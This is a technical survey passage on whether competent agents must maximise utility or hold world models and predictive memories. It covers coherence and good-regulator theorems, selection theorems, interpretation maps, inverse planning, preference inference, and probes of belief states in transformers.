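If utilities can depend on whole histories, every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function. For any policy π, let u(h) = 1 if π gives a positive probability to every action in h at the point where it occurs, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π takes only actions to which π gives positive probability, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible, in every environment. If π is deterministic, any agent with a positive chance of acting differently gets less.

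The proof applies to a thermostat and to an agent that opens the left-hand door whatever it has heard. The claim that an agent maximises the expected utility of some history therefore rules out no behaviour.

Restricting the agent to Markov rewards does not help much. A reward of 0 for the action a policy prescribes and −1 for any other makes any stationary deterministic policy in an MDP optimal. Abel and colleagues found limits on what Markov rewards can express, but these concern sets and rankings of policies, so they do not contradict this result.

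The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain how an agent would choose among many different gambles. But an observer who sees only one history, and allows the agent's preferences to depend on every detail of it, can never show that the agent has violated the axioms. To predict anything from the claim that a system maximises utility, one has to restrict the utility function.

### Valuing only the final state

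One reply is that theorems about coherent choice concern utility over a specific kind of thing, such as final states. The toy coherence theorem assumes a deterministic MDP with a fixed last step, where only the final state has value. The agent sees the state, and its action can depend on the state and the time. If all final states have equal value, every policy is optimal, but the theorem shows that some policies are optimal only in that case.

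A robot lives in three rooms, A, B and C, arranged in a ring. At each step it can stay or move to either neighbouring room, and its policy is always to stay. If this policy is optimal when the robot starts in A, then ending in A must be worth at least as much as ending in B or C, since the robot could have moved to either. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three rooms must have equal value. The policy therefore can't be optimal from every starting room if the robot prefers to end up in some rooms over others.

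The general proof uses the same inequalities.

1. Whenever the policy would lead to final state f from somewhere that also gives access to g, optimality requires v(f) ≥ v(g). Draw an arrow from f to g.
2. If the arrows connect every final state to every other, in both directions, all the values must be equal.
3. If they do not, then for some f and g no chain of arrows leads from g to f. Assign 0 to g and to every state that the arrows reach from it, and 1 to the rest. No arrow leads from a 0 to a 1, so the policy is optimal for these unequal values.

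The theorem also has a version for imperfect agents. If the robot that stays put is always within ε of the best result, no two rooms can differ in value by more than ε. The theorem does not involve money pumps, the exploitative trades that a later section examines.

This answers the objection that utility maximisation is always an empty description, but the conditions are demanding. The theorem requires comparing what the robot would do from different rooms. A single run that ends in A doesn't rule out utility maximisation, since A may be the best room.

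The argument also works only if different routes can end in the same state. If the final state records the route, each ending has only one route, and every policy is optimal for some assignment of unequal values to the endings. Including the route in the state therefore lets a reward express more goals, but the theorem then rules out no policy. Real situations nearly always contain some trace of how they arose, so anyone applying the theorem has to decide which traces to ignore.

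Hidden states cause a separate difficulty. Suppose the robot cannot see which room it is in and starts in each with probability 1/3. Every sequence of moves leaves those probabilities unchanged, so staying put is optimal no matter how much the rooms differ in value. A coherence theorem for POMDPs would have to separate the agent's values from its beliefs.

Defenders of the theorem can allow some rewards along the way. If the reward at every step can be chosen freely, any policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards, but the theorem still constrains behavior over stretches without rewards. It is therefore most relevant to an agent that carries out long plans for a distant result. It does not show that capable agents have such goals. Someone who wants never to lie cares about how a result is reached as well as the result itself, and the theorem does not make that preference irrational.

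### Simple goals against simple policies

Another reply is to accept that every behaviour fits some utility function, and to look at which explanations are simple. An observer who expects simple goals and simple beliefs will make different predictions from one who expects simple policies, even if neither rules out any behaviour.

A maze with 100 cells and four possible moves in each has 4¹⁰⁰ tables that assign a move to every cell, but only 100 goals of the form "reach cell x by the shortest route". If a robot heads for its charger from a few cells, we can use that goal to predict its moves in the others, whereas knowing a few entries of an arbitrary table doesn't help predict the rest. If someone then blocks the usual corridor, a rule such as "turn left at the junction" predicts that the robot will keep turning left, but the goal predicts a detour once the robot has had a chance to learn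 about the obstacle.

The utility function in the triviality proof does poorly by this standard, because describing it requires describing the entire policy, and it predicts no more than the policy does.

The strength of this reply depends on the language used to measure simplicity. "Never lie" is about as short when written as a utility over histories as it is when written as a rule, but as a utility over final states it would need an enormous list of the traces that lies leave. If the language for policies allows "plan the shortest route to the charger", then the simple goal also yields a simple policy, and the two approaches differ by little more than the length of the planning procedure. The difference is largest when policies link situations directly to actions.

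Within such a language, the claim that capable agents have simple goals is a prediction that observations can count against. The coherence theorems do not imply it, since they place no limit on how complicated a utility function may be. Evidence for it has to come from how particular agents behave when a simple goal and a simple rule lead to different actions.

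## Testing the claim that a competent agent must keep a predictive memory

A belief state is enough for optimal action, but that does not make one necessary. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* asserts that it is necessary without proving it. Several theorems are meant to establish something similar, but they differ in their assumptions about the agent's tasks and in their definitions of a model.

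Knowledge of how the world works is different from memory of what has happened so far. In the tiger problem, the agent may know that it hears correctly 85% of the time. This fact never changes, so a designer can build it into the policy. The agent may also remember how many more sounds have come from the left than from the right, which changes with every sound. A belief state depends on both, but an agent could have one without the other.

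### Conant and Ashby's regulator

The best-known attempt to prove the claim is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970) presented it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* as proof that model-making is compulsory. In their set-up, an event s in the system and an action r by the regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each event. It succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

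The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with two actions that lead to different outcomes.
2. Shifting some probability towards the more common of these outcomes lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.
3. In an optimal regulator, all the actions that may follow a given event therefore lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of them and drop the rest, which leaves a function from events to actions.

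Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this simplest kind a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's events. This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can see the tiger and can also walk away. If it always walks away, its outcome is always the same and so has zero entropy. Its function from events to actions is constant, so the agent counts as a model of the tiger even though its actions don't depend on where the tiger is. Success in this sense also doesn't require a good outcome, since an agent that always opens the tiger's door achieves zero entropy too.

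The proof also assumes that the regulator's input is the event itself, so it does not address how a regulator would infer something it cannot see, which is the purpose of a belief state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call them unnecessarily complex. The claim in their title about "every" good regulator therefore depends on a preference for simple regulators.

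Making a model more usually means reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that the theorem's title is false by that definition. The theorem shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves like one that first reconstructs the variables and then acts on them. The post modifies the theorem by adding a condition under which the simplest optimal regulator must build a model internally. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) instead considers how an observer can interpret a successful regulator, which the next section discusses.

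### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

A selection theorem needs a harder test than keeping outcomes constant. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent on many goals and shows that its choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities.

Their method works for the robot in the corridor if we let it see which cell it is in. A forward command moves the robot four cells with probability 0.6. To find this number from the robot's choices alone, an examiner gives it a compound goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

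- start by going backward, and then have at most k of the next ten forward commands from cell 1 end in cell 5;
- start by going forward, and then have more than k of those ten commands end in cell 5.

There is no time limit, so the robot can return to cell 1 as often as it needs to. Its only important decision is the first move, which commits it to "at most k" or "more than k". With k = 5, the probabilities of these are 0.37 and 0.63, so a competent robot goes forward first. With k = 6, they are 0.62 and 0.38, so it goes backward first. An examiner who sees the robot switch at 6 can infer that the unknown probability is between about 0.55 and 0.65. More commands would narrow this range.

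The theorem covers environments with finitely many visible states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent must be deterministic. For every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

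√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.6, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.073. The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the same agent's choices determine P only to within 0.015, so the agent could be treating the event as impossible.

The method can work even when an agent does not meet the demanding requirement to do well on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover it. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

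The theorem needs goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals for the next step without its choices placing any limit on an individual transition probability. They conclude that no procedure can even partially determine the probabilities from such an agent, which is slightly too strong. If the agent picks one action over another to reach a cell on the next step, we learn that the chosen action is at least as likely to get there as the other, though not how likely either is to get there.

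Richens and colleagues conclude from the main theorem that any agent that learns to handle many long tasks must also learn a world model. This is true if a world model is information that an observer could extract from the policy. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show how the agent uses this information, or whether it plans with it. A robot with a table of the correct first move for each value of k would pass the examiner's test without simulating anything.

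The theorem also provides no evidence about memory. The robot sees its cell, so it has nothing to infer from past observations. The theorem attributes to the robot only knowledge of how the world works.

#### Information in a policy for one reward

An agent that is good at only one task reveals much less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for a given reward. With n visible states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information. This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, with or without discounting.

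The proof relies on symmetry. If we swap the effects of forward and backward in one cell, the optimal action there also swaps. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

For a corridor with 26 cells and two actions, this comes to 26 bits, whereas a full description of an arbitrary environment of that size requires 1,300 independent probabilities. The policy is a list of 26 choices between two actions, so it also takes 26 bits to write down. The theorem therefore measures how much an observer learns from being told that a particular list is optimal. A robot that acquired the right list by luck would count as containing the same information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of an internal model.

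### The extension to hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it cannot see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to hidden states and to agents that choose at random.

For agents that can choose at random, Cifuentes sets a stricter standard of competence, a failure rate δ below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move always has at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever it knows. The estimates are less accurate than for deterministic agents, but their error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

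For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The examiner can ask the agent to choose between an event happening several times in a row and failing to happen several times in a row. Suppose the corridor robot would rather bet on one four-cell move than on one move of a different length, but would rather bet on one move of a different length than on two four-cell moves in a row. Then P > 1 − P and P² < 1 − P, so P is between 0.5 and about 0.62.

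The extension to hidden states works because the agent can succeed by moving at random after its first choice. For example, an examiner could ask where the tiger goes after the agent opens the right-hand door while the tiger is on the left. The tiger moves to a random door, so it ends up on the left again half the time. With its first action, the agent commits to a prediction that this will happen either at most k times out of n or more than k times. It then listens and opens doors at random until it has opened the right-hand door n times with the tiger on the left. These later actions don't change the odds, so the first choice reveals the same information as in a visible environment.

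Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive, because it applies even if every state looks the same, and he gives several reasons for caution.

- The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.
- The agent needs to reason only about its first choice.
- If the goals referred to observations instead, the result would fail. When every state produces the same observation, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer can't recover them from it.
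- Moving at random is slow. The result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer.

These points greatly weaken the theorem as evidence for a belief state. The agent in the example has to know that the tiger moves to either door with equal probability, but it doesn't have to know where the tiger is or how well it hears. The procedure therefore recovers T but not O, and an agent without O cannot compute a belief state. For the goals used in the proof, the agent only has to remember that it has made its first move. A general agent would need more memory for a goal such as opening the prize door on the next step, but the proof does not use such goals.

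### Bets on future observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses memory directly by testing the agent on what it will observe. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event that may occur in the observations that follow. The agent bets on whether the event will occur, the actions are then carried out for it, and it succeeds if its bet was right.

Let p be the true probability of the event given the agent's history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and one half. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent places the worse bet with probability w, its chance of success is 2mw below the best possible. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best possible chance, which gives

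regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

In the tiger problem, after two sounds from the left, the next sound also comes from the left with probability 0.829, a margin of 0.329 over one half. An agent that always bets on the right side has a regret of 0.79, and one that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.40. When the next sound is equally likely to come from either side, the margin is zero and every bet has zero regret. Low regret therefore constrains only the bets whose outcome the agent could have predicted with some confidence.

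#### The cost of confusing two histories

Suppose the agent remembers only the last sound. It then treats the histories "left, left" and "right, right, right, left" the same way. But the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.829 after the first history and 0.171 after the second, so the correct bets are opposite. If the agent bets on the left with probability x in both cases, it is wrong with probability 1 − x after the first history and x after the second. The average of these two probabilities is one half for any x.

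Nayebi's theorem on memory generalises this argument. An examiner draws pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and draws a test at random. Let q be the probability of drawing a pair that the agent's memory does not tell apart, together with a test on which the correct bets are opposite and both margins are at least γ. Nayebi calls q the witnessed aliasing mass. The agent's average regret must then be at least

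q × c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.3, the event has a probability of at least 0.8 after one history and at most 0.2 after the other. Then c = 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If q is 0.2, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.75/2 = 0.075. Both histories in the tiger example have margins above 0.3, so this bound applies if one time in five the examiner draws that pair of histories and a bet on the next sound.

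We can also use the theorem to bound aliasing from regret. If an agent's average regret is 0.03, the witnessed aliasing mass for γ = 0.3 is at most 0.08. The agent may still confuse some histories that call for opposite bets, but only ones that the examiner rarely draws.

This result shows that a competent agent needs a predictive memory when states are hidden. It assumes only low average regret, so it covers agents that make mistakes or randomize their choices. It also avoids the main weakness in Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the correct bets differ between the two histories and an agent that always bets the same way cannot do well.

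#### The memory depends on the test

The theorem requires an agent to remember only what the test covers, just as an information state need only track what affects the reward. Nayebi acknowledges this limit and describes necessity as relative to the task.

The bets are also separate from the agent's ordinary actions. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts. But an agent trained only to open doors may have no way of betting on the next sound, and opening doors well does not show that it would bet well. To apply the theorem to an ordinary task, one has to find decisions in the task that work like bets.

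At the junction of the T-maze, for example, an upward turn is a bet that the reward is in the upper arm, and the two possible cues make opposite turns certain to be correct. As γ approaches one half, c(γ) approaches 1, so an agent that confuses the two histories at the junction has an average regret of at least one half.

The result at the junction doesn't extend to the corridor, where the maze never requires the agent to bet on the correct turn. If an examiner stopped the earlier agent with the three-step clock halfway down the corridor and asked for such a bet, the agent could only guess, because the cue is not in its memory at that point.

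### What fair bets leave out

Good bets show that an agent knows which outcome is more likely, but they may not show how likely the agent takes it to be. Nayebi proves this with a device that shows zeros forever with probability r, which is greater than one half, and otherwise shows ones forever. The agent's actions have no effect on the device. For any event, the best bet depends only on whether an endless run of zeros would make it occur. An agent that knows r = 0.6 therefore places the same bets on every possible test as one that knows r = 0.9.

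An agent in the tiger problem needs this missing information to know when to stop listening, and the examiner can recover it with threshold bets. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between a bet on an event and a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning, rather than between betting for and against the event. A competent agent bets on the event when the event's probability p is above λ and takes the ticket when p is below λ. The examiner repeats the choice with K evenly spaced values of λ and estimates p as the share of choices in which the agent bets on the event.

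With K = 10, the tickets have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. After two sounds from the left, a perfect agent chooses to bet on another sound from the left over eight of the ten tickets, those with chances up to 0.75. The estimate is therefore 0.8, close to the true value of 0.829.

If the average regret over these choices is δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

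With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.01, this is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.15, so fairly small mistakes by the agent can leave its predictions uncertain. With a single ticket at λ = 0.5, the typical error can be as large as 0.5 even for a perfect agent, so the estimate may show only whether the probability is above or below one half.

An agent with low regret on enough threshold bets has a predictive memory in the sense that an examiner can recover its predictions from its choices. The examiner can do this for each of the tests that make up a predictive state. Nayebi also gives conditions under which the examiner can work out from these choices how the predictions should change after each action and observation. One condition is that the predictions change by a fixed linear rule, which Nayebi thinks may hold in restricted settings that an examiner can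 reset.

### Telling histories apart without storing a belief

An agent that stores every action and observation never confuses two histories, so it satisfies Nayebi's requirement on memory without calculating any probabilities. To place good bets, it also needs a policy that turns the record into the right choice, but this could be a Bayes filter, a learned rule of thumb or an enormous table. The theorem excludes memories that lose certain distinctions, but it does not determine what form the memory takes or how the agent uses it.

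Nayebi gets closer to a conclusion about the memory's form by assuming that the memory is minimal, meaning it makes no distinctions beyond those the confident bets require. Any two such agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must group histories the same way, although they may label the groups differently. In the tiger problem, the lead in sounds, the belief state and the predictive state group histories identically, so this result does not determine which of them an agent stores.

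The minimal memory may also be too small for an agent that updates its memory step by step. If an examiner asks only about the next sound, the histories "left" and "left, left, left" call for the same bet, so a minimal memory need not distinguish them. But if two sounds from the right then follow, the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.255 after the shorter history and 0.745 after the longer one. An agent that had merged the two histories could not separate them now, because the same sounds followed both, so it has to keep the distinction even while it makes no difference to the current bet. This is why an information state must predict its own next value, and it makes the case for a predictive memory somewhat stronger than Nayebi's theorem does alone.

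Some of Nayebi's further conclusions have names that suggest more than the proofs establish. The "informational modularity" result is that, if the tests fall into several groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions each group requires. A single undivided vector can do this, so the result does not show that the agent has separate modules. Nayebi also compares variables that track a change of circumstances to functional building blocks of emotion. The proof requires only that the memory differ between two circumstances when they reverse a confident bet, and one bit is enough for that. Nayebi presents the comparison as a claim about functional organisation, not about subjective experience.

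Exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which people may expect a world model to cover. Nayebi describes two machines whose next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever of two actions the agent takes. In one machine, a hidden coin alone determines the next state. In the other, the action determines whether the machine copies the coin or reverses it. If the agent takes one action and gets a 1, the other action would also have given a 1 in the first machine, but a 0 in the second. The transition probabilities are identical, so an agent can be perfect at every goal in Richens and colleagues' tests without knowing what the other action would have given.

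## Attributing beliefs and goals to a given system

The tests in the previous section start from a set of tasks and establish what a competent agent must keep track of. An observer may instead start with a system, such as a thermostat, a person or a trained neural network, and want to know what it believes and is trying to achieve. The observer can study how the system's internal state changes, watch what it does, or take measurements inside it.

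### Interpretation maps

To attribute beliefs to a physical system, an observer needs a rule that relates them to its internal state. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, call this rule an interpretation map, a function ψ that assigns to each internal state z a probability distribution ψ(z) over a hidden variable. The observer also attributes to the system a model of how the hidden variable changes and produces the system's inputs.

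The map must meet a consistency condition. If the system is in state z, receives input o and moves to z′, then

ψ(z′) = the Bayesian update of ψ(z) on o,

where the update uses the attributed model. The observer can let the system move and read off its new belief, or read off the old belief and apply Bayes' rule, and the two results must agree. If the model gives the input a probability of zero, Bayes' rule has no answer, and the condition allows any new belief.

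One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one after one kind of input and down by one after the other. They interpret it as working out which of two biased coins produces its inputs. One coin favours the first outcome by 75 to 25 and the other favours the second by the same margin, so a count of k means odds of 3ᵏ to 1. The same counter could track the lead in the tiger problem, where a count of k means odds of (17/3)ᵏ to 1. Its dynamics are the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them how reliable it takes its inputs to be.

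The condition concerns only the system's internal dynamics and the attributed model. The actual environment can be completely different from the model, so a counter connected to a broken microphone still has consistent beliefs, although they are wrong.

### Adding actions and a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend this approach to systems that act. They consider machines whose output depends only on their internal state. An observer can interpret such a machine as solving a POMDP if there is a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ for which:

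- the beliefs update correctly, given the inputs and the machine's own actions;
- in every internal state z, the machine takes the action that an optimal policy prescribes for the belief ψ(z).

The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need no physical counterpart, and the machine never receives the rewards. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation, and require only that the beliefs and goals fit the system's dynamics. They contrast this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent when doing so improves predictions of its behaviour.

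#### One machine, two sets of beliefs and goals

A machine with three internal states can illustrate the definition. It listens once, opens the door opposite the sound, and starts again.

| Internal state | Action | Next state after a sound from the left | Next state after a sound from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | listen | Heard left | Heard right |
| Heard left | open the right-hand door | Waiting | Waiting |
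| Heard right | open the left-hand door | Waiting | Waiting |

This machine does badly in the original tiger problem, where opening a door after one sound loses 6.5 on average. But it is optimal in two variants with a discount factor of 0.75. In both, as in the original, the tiger moves behind a random door after each opening, and the next sound carries no information.

| | Perfect hearing | Milder tiger |
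|---|---|---|
| Sounds that are correct | 100% | 85% |
| Reward for the tiger's door | −100 | −10 |
| Belief that the tiger is on the left in "Waiting" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief in "Heard left" | 1 | 0.85 |
| Belief in "Heard right" | 0 | 0.15 |
| Return in "Waiting" from listening, or from opening a door | 14.9 or −33.9 | 9.7 or 7.3 |
| Return after one sound from opening the opposite door, or from listening again | 21.1 or 14.9 | 14.3 or 10.2 |

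The definition allows both the interpretation in which the machine is certain where the tiger is and would lose a great deal by being wrong, and the one in which it is unsure and has less to lose. The inputs, actions and internal states are the same in both, so no observation of the machine alone could show which is right. The definition does exclude some combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, an observer cannot attribute to the machine both 85% accurate hearing and the original penalty of −100, because the machine would then be acting against its own interests.

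#### Too easy for some machines and too hard for others

If the observer may choose any POMDP, every machine that updates deterministically has an interpretation. The hidden states can be copies of the machine's internal states, with each input changing both in the same way. The observer can then attribute to the machine certainty about the hidden state. If the POMDP rewards the machine for following its own policy, the machine is also optimal, as it would be in an MDP. The definition is therefore informative only if the observer restricts the POMDPs in advance, for instance to those whose hidden states describe the machine's actual surroundings.

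Randomness creates the opposite problem, because a Bayesian update depends on the old belief, the action and the input, but not on chance events inside the machine. So if the machine might move to either of two states after the same possible input, both states must carry the same belief. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input can take a finite machine from any state to any other, however small the probabilities, all its states must carry the same belief.

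Suppose a fault in the three-state machine's memory could send it from any state to any other, once in a billion steps. Its behaviour would hardly change, but both of its interpretations would fail. Such a machine cannot count as solving any POMDP if it takes different actions in different states, because the definition makes the action depend on the belief. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition requires exact updating and leaves out approximate inference. An observer of a real brain or computer would need a version that tolerates small errors.

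### A regulator theorem that includes the observer

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as a model of a system if its actions were a function of the system's events. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo and colleagues use interpretation maps instead. In their setup, an agent and an environment both change in discrete steps without randomness. The observer chooses a good set of acceptable combinations of agent and environment states. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the combined system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

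Suppose a thermostat controls a room whose temperature is a whole number of degrees. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the new temperature. It turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The observer accepts any temperature from 18 to 22.

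If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. These four form a regulating set, which the observer can use to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. In the state "on", the thermostat believes the temperature is 19 or 20, and in the state "off", that it is 20 or 21. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities. They may lose information, but they must include everything the last reading left possible. For example, if the heater is on and the thermostat reads 20, the exact conclusion would be "20", but the heater stays on and the belief is again "19 or 20".

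The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator if and only if the observer can give it beliefs that meet three conditions:

- they update consistently;
- they include only environment states that are acceptable given the agent's own state;
- they are non-empty for at least one of the agent's states.

The proof is short because the regulating set and the beliefs contain the same information. The system always stays in the regulating set if and only if the beliefs update consistently. The regulating set lies inside the good set if and only if everything the agent considers possible is acceptable.

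This result covers every regulator of this kind, without Conant and Ashby's preference for simple ones, but the model it attributes may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Its attributed belief is the entire regulating set and never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change as evidence ruled out suspects. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, so success at regulation is not evidence that a system has beliefs in any demanding sense.

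#### What the observer contributes

Virgo and colleagues hold that the model depends partly on the observer, who has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use. The thermostat has a second regulating set with eight combinations, in which "on" goes with any temperature from 18 to 21 and "off" with any from 19 to 22. Nothing in the thermostat determines which set of beliefs is correct. The definitions also treat agent and environment almost symmetrically, so an observer could describe the room as regulating the thermostat.

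Whether the system stays inside a proposed regulating set still depends on its dynamics, and an observer can be wrong about it. Virgo and colleagues therefore regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real. They suggest that one might remove the observer's role by studying every possible boundary and goal together, by scoring the alternatives, or by finding biological reasons to prefer some of them. For an organism, the good set might contain all the states in which it is alive. This would give a reason to choose one goal, though several regulating sets could remain possible.

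### Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour

People usually attribute beliefs to one another without seeing each other's internal states. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) proposed that observers do this by assuming that others act rationally and inferring their mental states from their actions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea using POMDPs.

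In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck in the nearer of two parking spots. A building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see a Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns round and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants who judged this scenario inferred that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a rule such as "people want what they walk towards" would not produce this answer.

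The model gives the student a utility for each truck, a small cost for each step, and a probability distribution over which trucks are where. For a single action it computes

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

Here A is the action, D the desires, P what the student sees and S the situation. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after looking. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what the student can see from where he stands, how he updates his beliefs, and how he chooses an action. The model allows for mistakes by making better actions more likely instead of certain. Baker and colleagues fitted the strength of this tendency to the participants' judgements.

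In the first experiment, participants watched many such scenarios and rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs on seven-point scales. In the second, they used an agent's movements to infer which food carts were where. The model closely matched the participants' ratings in both experiments. Baker and colleagues compared it with three simpler models:

- one in which the agent always knows the true state of the world, as in an MDP;
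- one in which walking costs nothing;
- one that predicts ratings directly from the agent's movements, with 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

The MDP version could not reproduce the participants' joint judgements about beliefs and desires, because it cannot represent a false belief. The other comparisons also supported including the cost of walking and a model of the agent's mind.

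The "student" in these experiments was an animated triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. The results therefore support the view that people interpret behaviour roughly as if a POMDP described the agent, but they provide no evidence that the systems people interpret work that way.

### Behaviour does not determine both goals and rationality

Baker and colleagues' model assumes that the agent is approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. They assume the observer knows the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

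Any reward function is then compatible with any policy, because the planner might produce that policy whatever the reward. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem listens until one side is two sounds ahead and then opens the opposite door. All the following descriptions fit its behaviour:

| Attributed goal | Attributed planner |
|---|---|
| get the prize and avoid the tiger | chooses the best policy |
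| meet the tiger and avoid the prize | chooses the worst policy |
| do whatever the policy prescribes | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| avoid whatever the policy prescribes | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| none (the reward is always zero) | ignores the reward and follows the policy |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description does not solve this problem. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its goal and planner. Any such program can generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The last three descriptions in the table add only a few instructions to that program, so they are always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so we cannot use simplicity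 to distinguish an agent that wants the prize from one that wants the tiger and always chooses badly.

The result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the correct description is the shortest, so they restrict the claim to languages that express these basic operations briefly. They also argue that a realistic description of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones because it must specify many biases in detail. They present this as a conjecture, and their theorem about reversed goals does not rely on it.

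So an observer can use a simple goal to predict an agent's actions without showing that the agent has that goal. All the descriptions in the table predict the same actions, but they have different implications for how to help the agent. An assistant that accepted the second description would lead the agent to the tiger.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are plausible or what behaviour is approximately rational. People presumably share such assumptions, since they often agree in their judgements of one another. Baker and colleagues make one when they specify how the agent plans. When the state is hidden, even assuming rationality does not determine the agent's beliefs and rewards, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour, as the three-state machine shows. Baker and colleagues narrow the possibilities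 further by specifying what the agent can see and the penalty for each step.

### Looking for beliefs inside a network

If behaviour leaves several interpretations open, an observer can look inside the system. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. The symbols were the models' observations, and the transformers received only these, not the hidden states.

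The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer would have after seeing different sequences of symbols form a fractal in this triangle. The test for this fractal had four steps.

1. Train a network with four layers that reads up to ten symbols at a time.
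2. For each possible input sequence, record the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.
3. Calculate the correct belief after that sequence with a Bayes filter.
4. Use linear regression to find one matrix W and one vector c such that Wx + c is as close as possible to the correct belief, where x is the recorded vector.

This regression is called a linear probe. When applied to the last layer, it reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so fitting 64 numbers to a shape does not by itself explain the pattern.

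The result for Mess3 shows less than the picture suggests, because an observer could calculate the belief from the network's predictions alone. Each hidden state produces its own most common symbol 77% of the time and each of the others 11%, so the belief is a linear function of the next symbol's probabilities, which the network was trained to predict.

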